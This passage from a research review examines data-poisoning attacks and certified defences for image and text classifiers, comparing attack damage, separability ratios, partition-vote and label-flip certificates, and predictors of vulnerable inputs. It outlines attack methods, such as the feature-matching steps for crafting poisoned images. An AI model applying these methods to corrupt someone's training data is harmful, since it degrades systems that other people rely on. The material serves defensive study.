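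The other reason is that the ten-digit figure for logistic regression, 11.28 points, comes from a newer attack, Gradient Canceling. Under the improved min-max attack, which is from the same generation as the attacks on the pairs, logistic regression lost 2.79 points on ten digits, less than on fours and nines. These results don't show how much of the gap between the two attacks would also appear on a pair of digits.

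The ratios for ten digits come from the weakest pair. Pooling the other nine digits into one class would mislead, because an average over nine classes hides the one that is easy to confuse. Suya and colleagues show this with small convolutional networks, which reached more than 99% accuracy on MNIST and about 70% on CIFAR-10. When they compared each class with all the others pooled, the two datasets looked about equally separable. They found CIFAR-10 far less separable, as its accuracy would suggest, when they compared classes one pair at a time and kept the lowest value.

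### Linear classifiers on learned features

A network's earlier layers can serve as a feature extractor for a linear classifier. Amazon's SageMaker service, for example, trains linear models for images on top of pretrained extractors. If the extractor is clean and fixed, poison can affect only the linear classifier, and the theory for linear learners applies to the extracted features.

Suya and colleagues tested whether better features make such a classifier harder to poison. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, the small LeNet and the much deeper ResNet-18, and saved copies of ResNet-18 after different numbers of training epochs (passes through the data). Each saved network supplied features for the same task, telling trucks from ships. The attacker could set each feature to any value between its lowest and highest in the clean images.

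As the extractor improved, both Sep/SD and Sep/Size rose and the attacks did less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. The data, the labels and the type of classifier stayed the same, so this is good evidence that vulnerability depends on how a network represents the data and not only on the raw inputs.

The extractors had already seen the trucks and ships during their own training, however, which would be unusual in practice. Suya and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with those two classes held out of pretraining. The general pattern survived but weakened:

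| Correlation with error increase | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks and ships included in pretraining | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Same, ResNet-18 copies only | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Trucks and ships held out | −0.66 | −0.90 |
| Same, ResNet-18 copies only | −0.90 | −0.99 |

Suya and colleagues explain that the correlations are weaker because the two ratios no longer always rise together when pretraining leaves out the downstream classes. The correlations increase again when LeNet is excluded, so much of the drop comes from that one extractor, which has a different architecture.

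These correlations come from a handful of extractors, and they can't separate the effect of the ratios from that of everything else that improves with training. The number of epochs alone correlated with the error increase as strongly as either ratio did, at −0.95 in the original experiment and −0.99 in the repeat. A defender could fairly conclude that training a deep extractor for longer helped on this task, but it is less clear whether it helped by raising Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Suya and colleagues add that the base error also matters, since features that resist poisoning are of little use if they classify the clean data badly.

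### When the attacker has to supply images

In the truck and ship experiment, the attacker places points directly among the features. A real attacker has to supply images, and the extractor determines which features they produce. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of this constraint on classifiers for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The attacker in this study knows the frozen extractor and poisons only the labelled data for the linear classifier.

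The table gives the accuracy drops, in percentage points, at a 3% budget in two settings. In the first, a ResNet-18 learned its features from CIFAR-10 images without labels. In the second, which is transfer learning, a ResNet-50 learned its features from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and the linear classifier then adapted them to CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Features from CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy 89.71%) | Features from ImageNet (clean accuracy 93.03%) |
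|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the classifier's weights | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Inserting poisoned features directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Poisoned images, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Poisoned images, limited | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Feature matching, strict limit | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, looser limit | 12.44 | 33.45 |

An attacker who could insert features directly would do as much damage as overwriting the weights. Unconstrained poisoned images do almost as much, but they look like noise and have pixel values about 100 times larger than normal, so a simple filter would catch them. When the attacker must keep pixel values within the clean range and is penalized for moving away from the original image, most of the damage disappears, because small changes to an ordinary image seldom make the frozen extractor produce the features the attacker needs.

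Feature matching gets part of the way past this barrier in three steps:

1. The attacker picks a bad linear classifier as the target.
2. Gradient Canceling finds poisoned features that lead to it.
3. For each poisoned feature vector, the attacker looks for the clean training image whose features are closest, and adjusts that image to bring its features closer still while it stays near the original.

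The poisoned image keeps its original label. The limit in the table is the strength of the penalty for changing the image.

These results complicate the conclusion from the truck and ship experiment, because the ImageNet features gave higher clean accuracy but every attack did more damage when the learner used them. Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is more vulnerable, but their two settings differ in more than the origin of the features. The ImageNet extractor has a different architecture and pretraining method, produces 2,048 features instead of 512, and takes images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side, which may give the attacker 49 times as many pixels to adjust. Extra features tend to widen the feasible set along the weight vector, which the theory for linear learners associates with more damage. In the truck and ship experiment, by contrast, most of the extractors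 were the same network at different stages of training.

About 10% of the feature-matching poison in the transfer setting also had unusually large values, while the poison in the other setting stayed in roughly the normal range. Filtering out such values might therefore remove some of the difference between the settings. Linear classifiers on frozen features were also much less sensitive than fully trained networks to "unlearnable examples", an attack that slightly alters every training image so that a model learns a useless shortcut.

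### Applying the ratios to whole networks

When the victim trains the whole network on poisoned data, the feature extractor also changes. Suya and colleagues made a first attempt to extend their ratios to this case. They trained the network on clean data, treated its last layer as a linear classifier on the features below it, and computed Sep/SD and Sep/Size there for the weakest pair of classes. The feasible set is hard to handle because the network maps the set of permitted images to an irregular shape. They mention a method that could enclose this shape in a larger convex set, but their experiments used the range of each feature in the clean data instead.

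With similar networks, the ratios put MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order. Both rows use small convolutional networks and the 2022 attack:

| Dataset | Base error (%) | Error increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.0 | 4.3 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

With different architectures, the order reverses. Here CIFAR-10 has a ResNet-18, and both rows use the 2023 attack without limits on pixel values:

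| Dataset | Base error (%) | Error increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.8 | 9.6 | 4.58 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 6.36 | 0.24 |

Both ratios now rank CIFAR-10 as the safer dataset, but its error rose more. Even a correct ranking of two datasets would be weak support, since a guess would be right half the time.

The two tables also compare different models on the same data. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 attack reduced accuracy by 4.29 points for the small network and 5.54 for ResNet-18. ResNet-18's Sep/SD is 26 times as high and its Sep/Size 24 times as high, so by these ratios it should be much more robust, yet it lost slightly more accuracy. The small network misclassifies 31% of the images before any attack, so it has less accuracy to lose, much like the Smarket model. On MNIST, the ratios are lower for logistic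 regression than for the convolutional network, which matches the greater damage to logistic regression, although the unequal targets distort that comparison.

The ratios probably fail across architectures because they describe only the last layer of a clean network. Poison that damages earlier layers changes the features, and this change can't be measured on the clean features. Suya and colleagues expect the ratios to work better when the victim freezes a pretrained feature extractor, since the poison then can't alter it. They leave the comparison of different learners to future work and acknowledge that the attacks on networks may be too far from optimal to reveal the true order of vulnerability.

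### Capacity and regularisation

A model's capacity is, loosely, how many different patterns it can fit, and a penalty on large weights reduces it. In Hoang's theorem, the attacker's power grows with the number of parameters, but in experiments on MNIST, both networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters. A network with spare capacity may be able to fit the poison in one region of the input space without changing its predictions elsewhere, whereas a linear model has a single boundary for all inputs.

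The same reasoning explains why regularisation can backfire, as Koh and colleagues found on Enron. The earlier example had ten negatives at −1, two positives at 0, eight positives at 3, and one poison point at 3 with a negative label. Without a penalty, the poison raises the SVM's error to 10%. Suppose a strong penalty keeps the weight w at no more than 0.2. On the clean data, every intercept b from −0.8 to 0.4 gives the same total loss of 13.2, and any value between 0 and 0.2 classifies all twenty points correctly. The poison point adds a loss of 1.6 + b, so the lowest of these intercepts, −0.8, now gives the smallest total loss. The classifier then labels everything negative, and its error is 50%. The equal class sizes make this an extreme case, but the mechanism is general. A model that can't give the clean points large scores can do little to offset the effect of the poison.

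Regularisation should help where an attack exploits overfitting, as on the Dogfish dataset, so there is no reason to expect one penalty setting to be safest for all datasets.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* documents the effect of the attacker's substitute model, which also matters when comparing model classes. A model may look robust only because the poison was made for a different one. The problem is worse for decision trees and forests, because the influence, KKT and Gradient Canceling attacks all need the gradient of the victim's loss, which ordinary trees don't have. The 2026 comparison of a random forest with two linear models used label flipping and backdoors, so it can't show how a forest would fare against poison designed for it.

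## Predictions and guarantees for single test points

The attacks, certificates and ratios so far give one number for a whole test set. Other researchers look at one test input at a time and ask how many training examples an attacker has to change before the model gets that input wrong. This number is the input's threshold. If every input has a high threshold, the dataset is safe, because an attacker who can't flip any single prediction can't raise the overall error. Low thresholds are harder to interpret, since the changes that flip one prediction may not change any others.

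### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how high a threshold can be. Their idea is that inputs that take a lot of clean data to learn take little poison to corrupt. More exactly:

1. Take a test input and its most likely label. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts that label with at least a fixed probability τ.
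2. Then, for any learner and any training set of N examples, some attack makes at most order N/n changes on average and pushes the probability of the right label down to chance.

Inserting or removing one example counts as one change, so relabelling an example counts as two. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. The conjecture covers only learners that depend on the training data, which excludes, for example, a learner that always predicts "cat".

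Suppose a perfect feature extractor has sorted 1,000 training images into ten groups of 100, and the learner only has to match groups to class names. To name the cat group, it must see a labelled cat, and 22 random examples give it a 90% chance of that. If an attacker relabels 50 cats as dogs and 50 dogs as cats, which is 10% of the data, both groups contain the two labels in equal numbers. A learner that treats class names alike then classifies a cat correctly at most half the time. With 100 classes of ten images each, the learner needs about 230 examples for the same 90% chance, while the attacker needs to relabel only ten images, or 1% of the data.

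Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds for this task and for one in which every input has an unrelated label, so that the learner can only memorise. They also analyse classes that form round bell curves in many dimensions. There the poison an attacker needs depends on how much nearer the input lies to the centre of its own class than to the next one. If the difference is 2 standard deviations, the attacker needs about 17 times as much poison as when it is 0.1. (This uses their lemma on the distance between bell curves. Their final formula drops a factor of two from it.)

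The general argument resembles Kearns and Li's. It uses two data distributions under which the input has different correct labels. If δ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, a learner needs at least order 1/δ examples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make N examples from one distribution look exactly like a sample from the other by changing about δN of them.

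For other tasks the rule remains a conjecture, and it seems to fail when labels are noisy. Suppose one input appears with its correct label 51% of the time and with the wrong one 49% of the time (this example is not from the paper). A majority vote needs about 4,100 clean examples to be right 90% of the time, so with a million examples N/n is about 240. But the attacker has to insert about 20,000 wrong labels to force a tie, because the correct label leads by that many. If the correct label has 50.1%, N/n falls to 2.4 and the lead to 2,000. The ratio of the lead to N/n grows from about 80 to 800, so no constant factor can correct the rule. The argument from δ only shows that a learner needs at least 1/δ examples, and here it needs far more. The bell-curve proof also gives only a lower bound on n.

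### Certificates from partitions and votes

A defence called Deep Partition Aggregation can tolerate order N/n changes, whether or not that is the limit. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many partitions, using only the example's own content.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each partition.
3. The models vote on each test input.

An inserted or removed example affects one partition and therefore at most one vote. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 250 partitions hold 200 images each. If 150 models vote "ship" and 50 vote "truck", an attacker has to insert or remove at least 50 examples to change the prediction. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the data or the attacker's method.

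With more partitions, the attacker has to change more votes, but each model learns from less data. If a model needs n examples to be reliable, the defender can use about N/n partitions, so the defence tolerates on the order of N/n changes. Wang and colleagues tested this link by training on altered copies of the images, a standard way to get more out of little data. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half the data to match their old accuracy, and the defence could withstand roughly twice as many changes. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the tolerance more than tripled.

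### Certificates against label flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify predictions against an attacker who can only change labels. Imagine that the defender flips every training label at random with probability q, trains a classifier, and repeats this endlessly. The prediction for a test input is the majority vote of all these classifiers. If the majority is large, a few adversarial flips can't overturn it, because they change the distribution of noisy training sets only slightly. With two classes, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

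r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q / (1 − q)))

where p is the majority's share of the vote. At q = 0.3, a share of 99% certifies only four flips. To certify 500, the minority's share has to be below about 10⁻¹⁴⁸, which no amount of sampling could confirm. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use least-squares classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and bound the vote with a formula. They never need to draw the random labels.

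The table shows the share of test inputs that the classifier predicts correctly and certifies against the stated number of flips. It also shows the accuracy of an undefended classifier when an attacker chooses a separate set of flips for each test input.

| Dataset | Label flips | Share of training labels (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undefended accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 100 | 0.8 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
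| MNIST 1–7 | 500 | 3.8 | 74.7 | 46.7 |
| MNIST 1–7 | 1,000 | 7.7 | 66.7 | 15.0 |
| Dogfish | 10 | 0.6 | 86.7 | 29.3 |
| Dogfish | 50 | 2.8 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| Dogfish | 100 | 5.6 | 51.7 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | 50 | 0.2 | 58.1 | – |
| IMDB | 200 | 0.8 | 48.0 | – |
| IMDB | 300 | 1.2 | 44.1 | – |

Each figure uses the noise level q that works best for that number of flips, while a real defender would have to choose one in advance. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% against any number of flips, so the IMDB certificates are worthless beyond about 0.4%. (The last two IMDB figures are exact multiples of 1/102, which suggests that they come from only 102 film reviews.)

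The datasets rank in the same order as in the attack experiments, with MNIST 1–7 the most robust and IMDB by far the least. The features probably explain part of this. The two image tasks use networks pretrained on related images, while the IMDB classifier averages ready-made word vectors, most of which have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. The IMDB classifier is only about 79% accurate without an attack, compared with 94.5% for the smoothed classifier on MNIST 1–7.

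### Why the thresholds don't add up

Suya and colleagues argue that such guarantees overstate the danger of indiscriminate attacks. The attacker in the table can use a different poison set against each test input, whereas an indiscriminate attacker must choose a single set that harms as many inputs as possible.

Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under the worst single attack, as an artificial case shows. Suppose the training set has 100 distinct inputs with ten correctly labelled copies each, and the learner memorises the majority label of each input. Eleven mislabelled copies flip the prediction on any one input, so certified accuracy is zero at a 1.1% budget. But eleven poison points can flip only one of the 100 inputs, which raises the error by 1 percentage point. Flipping them all takes 1,100 poison points.

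The other case is the earlier classifier with one weight and no intercept, trained on 1,000 clean points at −1 and +1. If the attacker can place points as far out as 40, every input has a threshold of 26, and the same 26 points flip the weight's sign, which reverses every prediction.

So thresholds add up when all predictions depend on the same few parameters, but they hardly add up when each prediction depends on its own neighbourhood of the data. Real models fall somewhere in between.

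On CIFAR-10, there is a large gap between what the defence certifies and what known attacks achieve. Wang and colleagues tested the unimproved defence with at most 250 partitions, so an attacker never has to change more than half the votes, or 125. That is 0.25% of the training set, so at 0.5% poison the defence certifies 0% of the test images. Gradient Canceling, the strongest indiscriminate attack known in 2023, cut accuracy only from 95% to 81%, even with 3% poison and no limit on pixel values. The models differ, and a better attack may exist, but the certificate is clearly a poor guide to how an ordinary network would fare.

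On Dogfish too, an attacker who flips 25 labels, 1.4% of the training set, can make the undefended classifier misclassify any one of 99.5% of the test images, choosing the flips separately for each image. The single 3% poison set in the attack experiments raised the error by at most 31 percentage points, even though it was overfitted to the test images.

Defenders of these certificates reasonably reply that the certificates guard against a stronger attacker on purpose. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of loan or parole decisions, where a guarantee that 95% of people get the right answer is little comfort to someone in the other 5%. Wang and colleagues add that one can always turn thresholds for single inputs into statistics for the whole test set, but can't easily do the reverse. Certified accuracy is also still a valid lower bound on the defended model's accuracy under any single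 poison set within the budget. But it's a poor basis for saying that one task is more vulnerable to indiscriminate poisoning than another.

### Predicting which inputs are easy to poison

Targeted attacks also succeed far more often on some inputs than on others, which an average success rate does not show. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports 900 attacks on photographs of planes in CIFAR-10, each of which tries to make the network assign one test image to one chosen wrong class. The attacker makes changes too small for people to notice in 1% of the training images and keeps their labels. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight training runs and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

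The proposed predictor of a test image's vulnerability to poisoning requires only clean training data. A defender trains the network 100 times from different starting weights, for 40 epochs each, and records after every epoch whether it classifies the test image correctly. The share of correct predictions is the image's "ergodic prediction accuracy". Images that the network classifies correctly early and consistently should be harder to poison than images whose predicted label keeps changing.

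For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. The network's final confidence can't replace these scores. In one test, images with 99.85% confidence resisted more than half of the attacks, while images with 99.99% confidence but a less steady training history resisted fewer than one in ten.

Comparing only the extremes makes the predictor look better than it is, though. On 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for the attack above, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and −0.51 for another attack. The predictor failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 images each. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of the high-scoring images, which were predicted to be harder to attack, and on only 25% of the low-scoring ones. The suggested reason is that the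 network underfits so badly that its training history is mostly noise.

Two other measures also depend on which wrong class the attacker wants. The first is the size of the single training step, taken on the test image with the wrong label, that makes the clean network predict that label. The second is Lu and colleagues' minimum budget τ for the network that this step produces. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the experiment compares the wrong class that is easiest to induce with the one that is hardest. Each measure ranks the two correctly for eight of the ten classes, but the differences are usually small compared with the spread between images.

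High success against single images doesn't imply large indiscriminate damage. Gradient Canceling lowered the same architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 14 points, even though it used about three times as much poison.

### Fifteen datasets and the fewest label changes

Gupta and colleagues compute thresholds for linear classifiers without knowing how the victim trains. For a given test input, the threshold is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input the wrong answer the attacker wants.

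Their proof that the problem is NP-complete uses a reduction from vertex cover, the task of finding the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. Each node becomes a negative training point and each link a positive one. Flipping the labels of a set of nodes allows the wrong answer exactly when those nodes touch every link, so a fast method for computing thresholds would also solve vertex cover quickly.

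The lower bound on the threshold comes from splitting the training set into small blocks, solving each block exactly with an integer-programming solver, and adding up the results. This is valid because any classifier that gets the test input wrong has to misfit at least the minimum number of points in every block. The upper bound comes from training a classifier on the n training points plus n + 1 copies of the test input with the wrong label. The labels to flip are those of the training points that this classifier gets wrong.

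The table shows eight of the fifteen datasets, with bounds averaged over the test inputs. The last column gives how often the retrained model gave the test input the attacker's label after the labels from the upper bound were flipped.

| Dataset | Lower bound (% of labels) | Upper bound (% of labels) | Success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-written digits, 0 or 4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17 |
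| Letters, D or O | 0.1 | 2.9 | 55 |
| Essay scoring (BERT features) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 22 |
| Census income | 0.1 | 3.2 | 33 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 0.0 | 12.9 | 98 |
| Emotion in text (BERT features) | 4.8 | 18.4 | 97 |
| Tweets (word counts) | 0.0 | 23.6 | 100 |
| Loan applications | 1.0 | 31.7 | 93 |

Judged by these thresholds alone, handwritten digits are the easiest of these tasks to poison and loan applications the hardest, which reverses the pattern in the attack experiments. Much of the reversal comes from the definition of the threshold, which makes noisy, poorly separated tasks look robust. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label after the flips, so any training point that a linear model would misfit anyway counts towards the threshold. If the best linear model is wrong on a quarter of a dataset, the threshold is at least a quarter, even if the victim's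 model already misclassifies the test input.

The last column also supports this. Flipping about eleven labels in the digit data makes the wrong answer possible for some linear classifier, but ordinary training chose such a classifier only 17% of the time. The wide gap between the bounds adds to the uncertainty. On the emotion data, the true average is between 4.8% and 18.4%, and for most datasets the lower bound is close to zero.

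### Why some subgroups are weaker than others

Some attacks target a subgroup of inputs, such as one class or a cluster of similar examples, instead of a single input or the whole test set. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) measures how hard it is to poison different subgroups of the same dataset. When the classes are poorly separated, the difficulty depends mostly on the overall distribution and varies little between subgroups. When the clean model is accurate, the difficulty varies much more, and the properties of the individual subgroup matter.

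This fits how a linear boundary behaves. If the classes overlap, a small shift in the boundary affects points of every kind. If the classes are far apart, most subgroups are too far from the boundary to be affected, but a few are vulnerable because they lie near it or in a direction where the clean data only weakly constrains it. The vulnerable 29% of the points in Long and Servedio's example form such a group.

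A model can therefore fail completely on a small group even when its overall error rises only slightly. The best attack on MNIST 1–7 raised the error by 2.4 points, as much as if the model had misclassified every member of a subgroup that makes up 2.4% of the test digits. An attacker who cares about that subgroup would call the dataset vulnerable, although it counts as robust under the usual 3% convention.
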